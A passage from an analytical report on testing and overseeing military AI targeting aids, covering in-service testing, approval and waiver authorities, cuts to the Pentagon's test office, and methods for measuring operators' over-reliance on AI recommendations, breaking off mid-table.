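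Testing is meant to continue after the operational test report, while the system is in service. The manual requires a monitoring plan, timely detection of *data drift* (a change in the inputs the model receives), and support for measures such as automatic alerts or a return to an earlier version. The programme manager must also define the criteria that will trigger new tests. Testing in service is harder than testing beforehand because nobody in a war zone labels the data with the correct answers. Analysts can count how many launchers the recogniser reports, but they rarely know how many it missed, which they need to calculate recall. They may have to rely on indirect signs, such as images that look less and less like the ones in the test.

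### Language models fall outside the manual

The manual fits the recogniser easily because it focuses on *supervised learning*, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. It does not apply to *generative AI*, which produces text or images, or to *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns a sequence of choices by pursuing a goal. The department said it planned to add both once test procedures had matured. Yet the manual's instructions to testers already include planning for "hallucinations", the false statements that generative models produce.

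The department does not seem to have closed the gap. In July 2026 the Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, still showed the December 2024 version with no changes. DOT&E announced in March 2026 that it would "reexamine and overhaul" test policy and manuals, which could well lead to a revision. The developmental guidebook also leaves generative AI testing to future releases.

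Suppose the Army adds a language model to its targeting software to summarise intelligence reports. An officer receives a ten-sentence summary of twenty reports about a vehicle, and one sentence states that the vehicle fired on Tuesday, which appears in none of the reports. A confusion matrix is not much help here, because the other nine sentences may be accurate, many different summaries would be acceptable, and the model may write a different one if the officer asks again. Testers would have to check each statement against the reports and decide which errors matter, since a wrong date may be trivial but an invented attack could get someone killed.

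Software of this kind is still subject to some testing. The department has a separate manual for the operational testing of software, and a programme can write its own tests for the language model. But there is no common, public procedure that would let an outsider judge how good those tests are.

In the annual defence act for fiscal 2026, Congress requires a standard framework for assessing the US defence department's AI models, including performance standards and test procedures. The framework is due by June 2027, and the department must finish assessing its major AI systems by January 2028. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, gives the text.

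*The NDAA*, a commentary by Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), points out two weaknesses in the framework. First, its timetable is slow when companies release new models many times a year. In June 2026 President Trump gave officials 120 days to update procurement so that the department could bring in the most advanced models quickly. Second, a system counts as "major" only if it has at least 500 users a year. A language model used by only 200 targeting officers would not qualify, however serious its errors, and it is unclear how far the framework would apply to it. The House Armed Services Committee's draft of the next defence act includes a section on deploying AI models rapidly and another on reporting AI incidents.

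### Assurance cases

An *assurance case* organises a programme's test results, which may run to hundreds of pages, into an argument. The author states a claim about the system, breaks it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence to each. The method does not depend on the type of model, so it could also work for software that contains a language model.

For the recogniser, the main claim might be that the system is dependable enough to direct analysts to launchers in open farmland, by day, from April to October. Four smaller claims could support it:

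1. The model finds at least 75% of launchers in these conditions. The evidence is its recall on the independent test set.
2. The compressed version on the drone performs as well as the original. The evidence comes from the integration test.
3. The system warns users when conditions differ from those in the main claim. The evidence is a trial with images of snow and darkness.
4. Analysts catch most of its wrong labels before they reach a commander. Nobody has collected evidence for this.

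The structure exposes the gap in the fourth claim, which a weighted score would hide, and shows which claims need new evidence after a change. If engineers retrain the model, the first three claims need new evidence, and the fourth probably does too, because the model will make different errors. If the Army only redesigns the screen, the evidence for the first two still applies.

However, an assurance case is only as good as its reasoning. The main claim is about open farmland, so if every test image came from one valley, the evidence is too narrow to support it, even if recall was excellent. The person who writes the case usually works for the programme and wants approval, so someone else should check it for flaws. The Department of Defense manual does not prescribe this format, but it tells test organisations to help write contracts that give them access to the developer's assurance documents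 on safety, software and mission performance.

### Who can approve, waive or halt fielding?

No single official controls the whole process. The table below lists the main decisions for the recogniser, or for an autonomous weapon that uses the same model.

| Official | Main decision |
|---|---|
| Programme manager | organises the testing and sets the criteria for retesting after fielding |
| Under Secretary for Research and Engineering | approves developmental test strategies for certain major programmes and advises on others |
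| Director, Operational Test and Evaluation | approves operational test plans, and exceptions to the manual, for programmes on an oversight list |
| Milestone decision authority | decides whether the programme moves to its next stage |
| Senior reviewers under Directive 3000.09 | approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding |
| Deputy Secretary | can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need |

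The operational test director can refuse to approve a test plan, and reports independently to the defence secretary and Congress on whether the testing was adequate and whether the system works. But the director only advises on how to act on the results. The decision belongs to the milestone decision authority, an official whose rank depends on the size of the programme, who can decide that an imperfect system is better than none despite a critical report.

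Autonomous weapons face an extra review. Basumallik and colleagues explain that the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve a weapon before formal development. Fielding it requires a second approval from the policy under secretary and the vice chairman, as well as approval from the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. Any of these officials can ask the deputy secretary for a waiver. Under the 2026 defence act, the department must notify Congress of each waiver within 30 days, stating the reasons for the waiver and how long it should last. Basumallik and colleagues recommend also requiring notice of extensions, so that a short waiver cannot last for years without Congress being told. The 2023 version of the directive sets these approvals, so the update that the president ordered in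 June 2026 may change them.

The recogniser would not go through the senior review, because it only labels images and a person chooses the target, but the same model would if it were used in a drone that picks its own targets. This distinction is reasonable, but it assumes that the person really chooses. If officers approve nearly everything on the list, the recogniser's errors have much the same effect as an autonomous weapon's, without the senior review. For systems that remove the operator, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) offers separate advice on testing.

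The manual provides for ways to disengage a fielded system but does not make a specific official responsible for withdrawing it when its performance drops. The board that Hegseth created to waive non-statutory requirements could presumably waive the manual's tests.

In the UK, the Ministry of Defence's directive makes named officers answerable for AI risks, which should make it easier to find out who accepted a risk. But the directive is an internal rule, whereas Congress wrote the American test director's duties into law and receives the director's reports.

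### Cuts to the test office

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its civilian staff and drop any work that was redundant or not required by law. The stated aim was to save more than $300 million a year. Albon (2025), in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon*, cites unnamed sources who said Hegseth ordered the cuts partly because the office planned to oversee tests of Golden Dome, a missile-defence project.

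GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists the office's authorised civilian posts by area, which add up to 89 in May 2025, 30 a month later and 45 in January 2026. A letter from two Democratic lawmakers, published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), cites the same GAO report for a starting figure of 126 rather than 89. Both sources give a low of 30, so the office lost about two-thirds of its posts by the table's figures and about three-quarters by the letter's.

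DOT&E's list of programmes also shrank, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. The drop probably overstates the loss of oversight, because DOT&E merged some entries when it reviewed the list. According to GAO, the remaining staff still had more work than they could handle, and some had to oversee types of weapon they knew little about. They told GAO the cuts made troops more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. The end of a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

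Oversight is weakest for the programmes that field systems fastest. The *middle tier of acquisition* lets programmes skip some of the usual steps. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, reports that DOT&E received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand its oversight of these programmes. In February 2026 its oversight list included 15 of roughly 110 such programmes. Some of its staff feared that the armed services could use the route to avoid operational tests, but nobody has shown that they do. The low number may partly reflect the lack of a clear legal requirement to include these programmes.

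The office that oversees the responsible use of AI is also understaffed. By February 2026 it had filled three of its ten authorised posts, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

Outsiders now find it harder to check the results. In the summer of 2026 the department removed DOT&E's annual reports from the office's website, saying this would strengthen operational security. The watchdog group POGO found that the files were still online in mid-August, though nothing linked to them, and published its own links. The lawmakers argue in their letter that the reports were already unclassified, so it is hard to see what the removal protects. A detailed list of weaknesses could still help an enemy, even if each item is harmless alone, but that is a better reason to edit the reports than to remove them all.

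It is too early to tell how much the cuts have damaged testing. In fiscal 2025 DOT&E judged 16 of 26 test efforts adequate, six partly adequate and four inadequate, a similar split to the previous nine years. But the fiscal year ended only four months after the cuts, and teams had probably planned many of those tests well before the cuts. The figures also cover all kinds of weapons, so they are weak evidence about AI testing.

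### Faster fielding and independent testing

The best argument for speed is that delay also leads to deaths. Without the recogniser, tired analysts will miss launchers that it would have found. After two years of testing, it may recognise only vehicles the enemy no longer uses. Basumallik and colleagues quote a stronger claim from Hegseth's AI strategy, that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that in November 2026 Hegseth reissued guidance meant to shorten the approval process for weapons that shoot down drones.

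Reformers also object to testing that comes too late. If the operational test is the first time a real targeting cell sees the recogniser, the company may have to rebuild a finished product. DOT&E itself wants to greatly reduce, and perhaps eliminate, the divisions between company, developmental and operational testing, because faults are much cheaper to fix early. In December 2025 GAO made 13 similar recommendations, including earlier involvement of testers and continual user feedback. The department fully agreed with seven and partly agreed with five. According to the lawmakers' letter, it had not carried out any of them by August 2026.

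The argument for independent testing is mainly about incentives. The company wants to sell the recogniser, and the programme manager has a schedule to keep. Either may sincerely believe that a bad result in fog was a fluke. According to the letter, Congress created DOT&E in 1983 after rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun failed its tests. Independent testers still find serious problems. In fiscal 2025, DOT&E found only four of the 11 systems it could assess to be fully effective, and three of 13 to be fully suitable. The samples are small, but over the previous nine years only about half the systems passed either test.

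Defenders of the cuts say that the office duplicated work and that a smaller one saves money, while critics expect costly mistakes (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). Both could be right, because a few hundred million dollars a year is a lot for an office, but one failed weapon programme can waste more.

People on both sides of this dispute want testers involved earlier, so speed and independence conflict less than the dispute suggests. But early involvement takes more of the testers' time, and the office now has fewer testers. Combined testing also poses a particular problem for AI, because the independent test set is useful only while developers cannot see it, and the company's engineers may be in the room during a combined test. If they take the images and train the next version on them, the Army loses its best check on the recogniser.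 Someone outside the company has to hold the images, run the model on them and decide how much of the result to share.

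## How can operators' over-reliance be measured?

To measure over-reliance, testers have to record whether each recommendation was right and whether the operator accepted it. Testing a recogniser on an independent set of images measures how often it is wrong, but not what officers do with its wrong labels.

### The two-by-two table

These two facts give four possible outcomes:

| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
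|---|---|---|
| **System right** | correct acceptance | under-reliance |
| **System wrong** | over-reliance | correct rejection |

The *over-reliance rate* is the share of wrong recommendations that the operator accepts, written P(accept | system wrong), where the bar means "given that". The *under-reliance rate* is the share of right recommendations that the operator rejects, or P(reject | system right). Each rate is calculated only from its own row, so the large number of right recommendations doesn't affect the over-reliance rate.

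Suppose two targeting crews receive the same 200 recommendations, of which 180 are right and 20 are wrong. Rejecting a wrong recommendation counts as a correct decision.

| | Crew A | Crew B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted (of 180) | 171 | 162 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 20) | 12 | 3 |
| Correct decisions (of 200) | 179 (89.5%) | 179 (89.5%) |
| Over-reliance rate | 60% | 15% |
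| Under-reliance rate | 5% | 10% |

Both crews made 179 correct decisions out of 200, but Crew A accepted four times as many wrong recommendations as Crew B. Accuracy is a poor measure of over-reliance here, because a crew that approved all 200 recommendations without checking them would have made 180 correct decisions.

The overall acceptance rate is even more misleading. The system was right 90% of the time. Crew A accepted 91.5% of its recommendations, which would put the crew almost exactly on the diagonal of a calibration plot. Crew B accepted 82.5% and would look under-reliant.

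Which crew is better depends on the harm each error does. Compared with Crew A, Crew B accepted nine fewer wrong recommendations and rejected nine more right ones. If striking a logging truck is worse than missing a launcher, Crew B did better. A report that gives only the over-reliance rate or only the under-reliance rate hides this trade-off. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. Thirteen reported an over-reliance rate, but only eight an under-reliance rate.

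The table also doesn't show how the operator reached the decision. An officer who studies the video and is still fooled is counted in the same cell as one who approves the line after a second. Logging whether the officer opened the video helps distinguish the two. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021), a review of 30 measures, treats this kind of checking as a separate measure of behaviour and notes that people weigh it against the time and effort it takes.

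### Discrimination and willingness to accept

A crew may have a high over-reliance rate because it is bad at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, or because it accepts nearly all of them. *Signal detection theory* separates these two causes. It treats a right recommendation as the signal, so accepting one is a *hit* and accepting a wrong one is a *false alarm*. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses the same convention.

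In a simple model, each recommendation seems more or less plausible to the officer. Correct recommendations seem more plausible on average, but some wrong ones also seem plausible, so the officer's impressions form two overlapping bell curves, one for correct recommendations and one for wrong ones. The officer accepts every recommendation above some threshold of plausibility.

*Discrimination*, or d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. When d′ is zero, a person cannot tell signal from noise, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains. The *criterion*, or c, is the position of the officer's line relative to the midpoint between the peaks. The officer leans towards accepting when c is negative and towards rejecting when it is positive.

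If H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate, then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(95%) is about 1.64. For the two crews:

- *Crew A*: z(95%) = 1.64 and z(60%) = 0.25, so d′ is about 1.4 and c is about −0.95.
- *Crew B*: z(90%) = 1.28 and z(15%) = −1.04, so d′ is about 2.3 and c is about −0.12.

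Crew A is worse than Crew B at telling wrong recommendations from correct ones, and is much more inclined to accept whatever the system recommends. Crew B leans only slightly towards accepting.

This affects the choice of remedy. Suppose a commander orders Crew A to be more suspicious, and the crew moves its line until it accepts only 15% of wrong recommendations, like Crew B. If its discrimination stays at 1.4, it will also reject about 65 of the 180 right recommendations, whereas Crew B rejects 18. To match Crew B, Crew A needs to get better at recognising errors, perhaps with clearer video or more time.

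A negative criterion, which means leaning towards accepting, is reasonable when nine recommendations in ten are right. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, describes over-reliance as a criterion too lenient for the stakes. In the standard model, the best criterion depends on how often the system is wrong and how bad each kind of error is. Given how well Crew A tells right recommendations from wrong ones, its criterion is the best one if accepting a wrong recommendation is about 2.4 times as bad as rejecting a right one. For Crew B, the figure is about seven. If striking a civilian truck is 20 times as bad as missing a launcher, both crews are too lenient.

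The criterion can count as evidence of over-reliance only after someone states how harmful each kind of error is. Officers may be reluctant to put a number on that harm, but a crew that approves targets has to set a threshold for approval, and that threshold implies a number even if no one writes it down.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* treats an error in the AI's work as the signal, so a hit is a caught error. This leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c, so a test report should state which convention it uses. Also, z is infinite at 0% and 100%, which are common results when a test contains few errors. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total. If Crew B had accepted none of the 20 wrong recommendations, its false-alarm rate would become 0.5 ÷ 21, or 2.4%. The formulas also assume that both bell curves are equally wide. Every figure here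 is rough because there were only 20 wrong recommendations.

### Answers before and after advice

Crew A accepted 12 wrong recommendations, but it might have made some of the same mistakes without the system. To find out, testers can ask officers for their own answer, show them the system's advice, and then let them revise their answer. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used this method. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) also used it, in a target identification task for American military cadets.

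The simplest measure is the *switching rate*, the share of answers that people change after seeing the system's advice. For numerical answers, researchers often use the *weight of advice*, which is how far a person's answer moved divided by the distance between their first answer and the advice. Suppose an analyst counts 40 vehicles in a convoy, the system reports 60, and the analyst settles on 55. The weight of advice is 15 ÷ 20, or 0.75. Neither measure shows over-reliance by itself, because moving towards advice is good when the advice is right.

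Newer measures take account of who was right. They use only the cases in which the operator's first answer differed from the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the usual names for the four outcomes:

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | right | correct self-reliance |
| right | wrong | wrong | over-reliance |
| wrong | right | right | correct AI reliance |
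| wrong | right | wrong | incorrect self-reliance |

*Relative self-reliance* is the share of right first answers that people keep when the AI's advice is wrong. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of wrong first answers that they correct when the advice is right. Ideally, both would be 100%.

Suppose Crew A's task was simply to say whether each vehicle was a launcher. Its over-reliance rate of 60% could then have arisen in very different ways:

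- *The advice did most of the damage.* The crew's first answer was right for 18 of the 20 vehicles that the system got wrong. It kept eight of those answers and abandoned ten. Relative self-reliance is 8 ÷ 18, or 44%.
- *The vehicles were hard to identify.* The crew's first answer was right for only ten of the 20. It kept eight and abandoned two. Relative self-reliance is 80%.

The crew accepts 12 wrong recommendations in both cases. But if the vehicles were hard to identify, the crew had made ten of the 12 errors before seeing any advice, so persuading officers to trust the system less would hardly help.

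Researchers disagree about what to call a case in which the operator and the system make the same mistake and the operator sticks with it. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compares three sets of terms. According to Raees and Papangelis, the traditional approach calls this case over-reliance, while relative self-reliance leaves it out. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* supports leaving it out, because nobody can infer reliance when the first answer already matches the advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly defines reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from the human one. Leaving out cases of agreement is sensible for measuring persuasion, but in targeting, agreement can itself discourage an operator from checking further. An officer who tentatively identifies a launcher might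 have opened the video to check, but may not bother once the screen shows the same label.

People sometimes rely too little on a system's advice. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. People who initially disagreed with the advice adopted it in only 34% of cases when it was right, and kept their own answer in 80% of cases when it was wrong. These rates give a d′ of roughly 0.4 and a c of roughly +0.6, so people were poor at telling good advice from bad and tended to reject both. Crew A's figures are not directly comparable, because they include the easy cases in which the crew and the system agreed from the start.

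Part of this stubbornness may come from the test method, which has people answer before they see the AI's advice. People who have just committed to an answer have a reason to defend it, and they have also looked at the evidence, which an officer in a hurry might skip. In a targeting cell, the AI's label is usually on the screen from the start, so a before-and-after test could find less over-reliance than the same officers would show at work. Only four of the studies in Raees and Papangelis's review tested people who saw the advice from the beginning.

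One solution is to compare separate groups. One crew identifies the 20 difficult vehicles without the recogniser and gets four wrong. A similar crew sees the same vehicles with the recogniser's wrong labels and gets 12 wrong. The extra eight errors are an estimate of the harm done by the labels, and no officer had to answer before seeing a label. Goddard and colleagues' review of clinical studies relied on such comparisons. But this method needs more officers, the two crews may differ in skill, and the result does not show which officers changed their answers because of the labels.

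### When the system gives no alert

None of these measures properly captures errors of omission. If the recogniser doesn't draw a box around a mortar team, the crew has no recommendation to accept or reject, so a log of recommendations won't record the error. An over-reliance rate calculated from that log could be zero even if the crew missed everything the software missed.

Psychologists often separate *compliance*, which is acting when the system gives an alert, from *reliance* in a narrow sense, which is not acting when there is no alert. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* measured compliance as the share of the aid's "target present" messages after which screeners rejected the bag, and reliance as the share of "target absent" messages after which they passed it.

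These formulas count agreement whether or not the aid was right. To measure errors of omission, testers have to look only at cases where the aid missed a target, and count how often the operator missed it too. They also need to know how often people miss the same targets unaided. Suppose a recogniser misses 20 launchers. Analysts working without it overlook six of these, and analysts working with it overlook 14. The omission rate is 70%, but 30% would probably have gone unnoticed anyway, so the recogniser's failure to flag the launchers accounts for about 40 percentage points.

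This is harder to test in drone footage than at an airport. The baggage aid gave an explicit answer for every bag, whereas a recogniser running on live video reports nothing nearly all the time. Testers have to know where every target is, including those that neither the software nor the analyst reported, and decide how long an analyst has to notice each one. They also have to record false reports, because an analyst who reports every object as a target will never miss one.

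### Trust questionnaires

Questionnaires are much easier to use, because officers can complete one at the end of a shift and nobody has to work out which recommendations were wrong. But the answers concern trust rather than reliance.

The Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) is a scale from the Institute for Defense Analyses in which people rate nine statements from 1 to 7. Four concern understanding, such as "I understand the system's limitations", and five concern performance, such as "The system performs consistently". Early validation with military-affiliated and civilian samples found that the items formed these two groups and that the scores predicted answers to related questionnaires. This is evidence that TOAST measures an attitude, but not that the attitude predicts behavior.

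In *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, a study for the Pentagon's operational test office, Porter and Fealing (2022) measured how people's use of an automated aid changed with the penalty for mistakes. They recruited 294 people online to sort pictures of bullets and empty casings. Participants could sort by hand or leave it to an aid called Helper, which was right 90% of the time for half of them and 60% for the rest. In the final round, they chose whether to use Helper for blocks of four objects, and the penalty for each mistake ranged from 1 to 100 points. The share who sorted by hand rose from 56% at the lowest penalty to about two-thirds at the highest.

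Porter and Fealing then compared each person's final TOAST score with how strongly that person's choices changed with the penalty. The correlation was −0.03, effectively zero. Neither the understanding items nor the performance items correlated noticeably more strongly. Scores did respond to experience with the system, falling after people had worked with the 60% version for a while and staying about the same for the 90% version.

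The experiment has weaknesses as a test of over-reliance. The participants were online workers paid a dollar or two. They decided whether to use Helper before seeing the objects, so they couldn't catch particular errors. The comparison used people's sensitivity to penalties, not simply how often they chose Helper. Porter and Fealing's result doesn't show that TOAST can never predict reliance, but it gives little support to their recommendation to use it widely to predict how people will accept new systems.

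The *Reliance Intentions Scale* sounds closer to behaviour because its ten items are about what a person would do, such as "I would rely on the robot without hesitation". In *Trusting Robocop* (Gallimore, Lyons and colleagues, 2019), 200 people watched a two-minute video of a security robot and then rated it. The scale's internal consistency was 0.96 out of a possible 1, which means that each person tended to answer the ten items similarly. *No Evidence for an Effect of the Smell of Hexanal on Trust*, an experiment on smell and trust in robots, reports 0.83 for the original study and 0.92 for its own.

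High consistency among answers is useful, but asking the same question in ten different wordings would also produce it. In Gallimore and colleagues' study, nobody worked with the robot, so the answers could not be compared with behaviour. An officer may start a deployment sincerely intending to check every label but stop doing so by the second week.

The US Army has tried to write a survey specifically for AI weapons. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, argue that existing questionnaires are too general for battle, and that researchers validated them mainly on civilians or inexperienced military personnel. They collected data from 114 soldiers at six events, from a tabletop exercise to live firing with drones and armed four-legged robots. They asked soldiers to compare AI with a human "battle buddy" in tasks such as providing covering fire and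 avoiding friendly fire.

This makes the questions more realistic, but the first version did not work well. A factor analysis, which looks for groups of items that people answer in similar ways, found four groups. Three were easy to interpret: following the mission plan, danger or negligence, and comparison with a soldier. The fourth contained positive statements about trust that ran in the opposite direction from what the researchers expected. Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that this version "may not be a clear measure of trust". They partly blamed confusing questions that asked about two things at once, and they plan to revise the survey. They also measured soldiers' reliance on the weapons in a virtual environment, but their article does not compare that reliance with the survey scores.

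Other questionnaires have similar gaps. The most widely used published scale is a 12-item checklist from 2000 by Jian and colleagues. *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* (Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, 2019) examined whether the scale biases answers towards higher trust, and Kohn and colleagues list this bias among its known weaknesses. Even more studies use questions the researchers wrote themselves, which makes their results hard to compare. *Validating Contextual Trust Assessment Instrument AI Enabled Systems Using MASTOPIA Testbed* (Lee, 2025) presents a newer questionnaire for test engineers, with questions about a particular machine and task. The pilot results were promising, though some participants seem to have copied and pasted their responses, and Lee's team was still studying how the scores relate to behaviour.

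### How well does stated trust predict behaviour?

Operators' stated trust is related to their behaviour, but not closely or consistently enough to replace observing that behaviour. Kohn and colleagues found that self-reported trust changes with a system's reliability but does not consistently match what people do. Raees and Papangelis reach a similar conclusion about appropriate reliance. Someone can report high trust in a system whose outputs mostly match their own judgement, yet be poor at noticing its errors.

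One reason is that people weigh their trust in a system against their confidence in doing the task themselves. In an older line of research that Kohn and colleagues describe, operators tend to use automation when their trust in it exceeds that confidence. An analyst who gives the recogniser a mediocre rating may still follow it when the video is so grainy that the analyst expects their own guess to be worse. Some researchers therefore ask about both trust and self-confidence. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* used the two answers to calculate "relative trust" in a face-matching experiment.

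Testers can compare people's estimates of a system's accuracy with the true figure, which they can't do with answers about trust. But these estimates can drift even when the system's accuracy stays constant, as it did in the three experiments in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026). People who reviewed how the system detected objects in images thought it got worse over time, while people who reviewed how it classified texts thought it got better. An operator's rising confidence is therefore not good evidence that the system has improved, or that the operator has learned where it fails.

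Low questionnaire scores can still be a sign to a programme that soldiers may refuse to use a system, and a low score for understanding may show that the instructions are bad. Questionnaires are least useful for predicting whether an officer will approve a wrong target, which is the most important question here.

Behaviour can mislead too if testers treat it as a measure of trust, because workload also affects it. This is less of a problem for a tester than for a psychologist studying trust, because the wrong target goes to the commander whatever the officer was thinking.

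### Interviews, probes and physiological signals

Once testers know that a crew accepts 60% of wrong recommendations, they need to find out why. Interviews are a good first step because they can reveal causes that an over-reliance rate can't. An officer might explain that the video takes 20 seconds to load, or that the previous commander complained about delays. But people forget, and they may not have noticed that they stopped checking. A junior officer may also be unwilling to admit it in front of a superior. Mezzacappa and colleagues held focus groups with soldiers and attached recorders and cameras to the soldiers' equipment during exercises, so that they could compare what the soldiers said afterwards with what happened.

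*Situation-awareness probes* test what an operator knows at a given moment. Testers can freeze a simulation, blank the screens and ask which of the last five targets were near houses. An officer who approved all five but cannot answer probably did not examine them closely. A correct answer is less informative, because an officer can remember the houses and still mistake a truck for a launcher. Stopping a task to ask questions can also change how people perform it, as Kohn and colleagues warn about questionnaires. After the first freeze, officers may start memorising details they would normally ignore.

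Physiological measures avoid most of the interruptions. Researchers have used heart rate, skin conductance, brain activity and eye movements to study trust. According to Kohn and colleagues, heart rate and skin conductance reflect perceived risk as well as trust, so an officer's pulse may rise because the label looks wrong or because shells are landing nearby. Brain measures have rarely been used with automation so far and would be awkward in a targeting cell.

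Eye tracking is more practical, because it can show whether the officer looked at the video before approving a target. If Crew A's officers didn't look at the video for 10 of the 12 wrong recommendations they accepted, that is strong evidence of automation bias, meaning that they stopped seeking information. If they looked every time, a more likely explanation is poor images or a label that shaped what they saw.

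## Do official assessments ask for over-reliance to be measured?

Official rules for military AI rarely require anyone to measure over-reliance. The main American manual for operational tests is binding but does not mention over-reliance. Two American guides do mention it and recommend checking how well operators' trust matches a system's performance, but programmes are free to ignore them. European and British documents describe the risk but do not specify how to measure it.

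Five questions are enough to compare these documents. Does the document mention over-reliance or a related problem, such as automation bias or poorly calibrated trust? Does it call for that problem to be measured? Does it specify which behaviour to record, such as how often operators accept wrong recommendations? Does it set a threshold? Is anyone required to follow it?

One of the American guides is an April 2024 framework from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) for testing how people work with AI systems. It belongs to a set of four, meant to build trust in AI, that CDAO (2024) announced that May. The main British document is the Ministry of Defence's directive JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024).

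| Document | Names the problem | Calls for a measurement | Specifies the behaviour | Sets a threshold | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US operational test manual | no | only of related abilities | no | no | yes |
| CDAO framework | yes, as calibration of trust | yes | partly: behavioural tests are one option | no | no |
| US developmental guidebook, section on teaming | yes, as automation bias | yes | no: names metrics without defining them | no | no |
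| European requirements HF-01 to HF-18 | partly: one mentions reliance | only of crew performance in general | no | no | no |
| European drone case study | yes, as calibration of trust | no | no | no | no |
| UK directive, paragraphs on reliance and influence | partly: AI's influence on operators | partly: staff should identify that influence | no | no | partly |

### The American manual for operational tests

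Under the Department of Defense manual, testers must evaluate "human-machine integration" when they judge whether a system is effective and suitable. Paragraph 3.3 lists eight matters for them to cover:

- what the system, including its user, is supposed to do and what might stop it
- usability
- accuracy, response time and the amount of work the system can handle
- how well the user can predict and interpret the system's actions, including outside its expected performance range
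- the "existence of confidence between the user and the DoD system", including the user's ability to interpret its decisions
- the user's ability to recognise unexpected behaviour and react to it
- the instructions and resources that users receive
- whether the human-machine team is effective and suitable

Neither this list nor the rest of the manual's procedures mentions over-reliance, automation bias or calibration.

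Confidence differs from calibration because people can be confident in a system that is performing badly. Suppose officers rate their confidence in a recogniser at 6 out of 7 after a daytime trial in which it was right 95% of the time. In the next trial, which includes decoys, the recogniser is right 40% of the time, but the officers again give it a 6. Because they were confident both times, the recogniser could pass this item in both trials. If their trust had been calibrated, their rating would have dropped sharply and they would have checked more labels.

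The wording could even favour over-reliant crews. Officers who have stopped checking the system rarely notice its mistakes, so they may well be more confident in it than officers who keep finding errors. The manual links confidence to the ability to interpret the system's decisions, but an officer can understand why the recogniser chose a label without questioning whether the label is right.

The manual counts the human as part of the system when it describes the system's tasks, so a tester could reasonably measure the accuracy of a whole crew's decisions. But accuracy has a different weakness, which is that it can be the same for crews with very different over-reliance rates, as it was for Crews A and B in the earlier example.

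A tester could still measure over-reliance under the manual, most easily under the item on unexpected behaviour. If the trial includes wrong labels, the tester can count how many the officers catch before a target reaches the commander. The over-reliance rate is the share they miss. Crew A would catch eight of 20 and Crew B 17. The tester should also count how many correct labels the officers reject, since a crew that rejected everything would catch every error.

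The item on prediction is also useful. Officers who expect correct labels in fog, where the recogniser often fails, do not know its limits, which is a warning sign of over-reliance but not a measurement of it.

Each programme's test strategy must include a plan for evaluating human-machine teaming, and testers could use that plan to commit in advance to measuring over-reliance and under-reliance rates. For programmes on the oversight list, the operational test director could ask for the plan to include both measurements before approving the tests.

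But a tester could just as easily follow the manual without measuring over-reliance. "Unexpected" behaviour could mean a frozen screen or a drone that flies off course. A recogniser with 90% accuracy will mislabel about one vehicle in ten, so an ordinary wrong label is arguably expected. A tester could disconnect the camera, watch the officers notice, and report that they recognise and react to unexpected behaviour.

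The manual also tells test organisations to define what makes a test adequate. Its two examples are how much the test images differ from the training images and how well they represent real operations. It gives no example for operators, such as how many wrong labels each officer saw. A test could therefore use thousands of varied images and still show its officers only two errors. The manual does call for "quantitative cognitive and physiological assessments" of operators to inform a system's development, but does not specify which ones.

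### American guidance on calibrated trust

The CDAO framework is much more direct. The Department of Defense's developmental guidebook summarises the framework, which sorts 13 concepts by the stages of a decision: observing and orienting, deciding, and acting. For trust and reliance, it recommends that testers measure trust "across operational conditions and evaluate calibration relative to system performance". This requires at least two figures for each condition, one for people's trust and one for the system's performance, so a single high confidence rating would not be enough.

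To see how well this comparison works, suppose that 150 of Crew A's 200 recommendations came in clear daylight and 50 at dusk:

| | Clear daylight | Dusk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Right | 145 (97%) | 35 (70%) | 180 (90%) |
| Accepted by Crew A | 141 (94%) | 42 (84%) | 183 (91.5%) |
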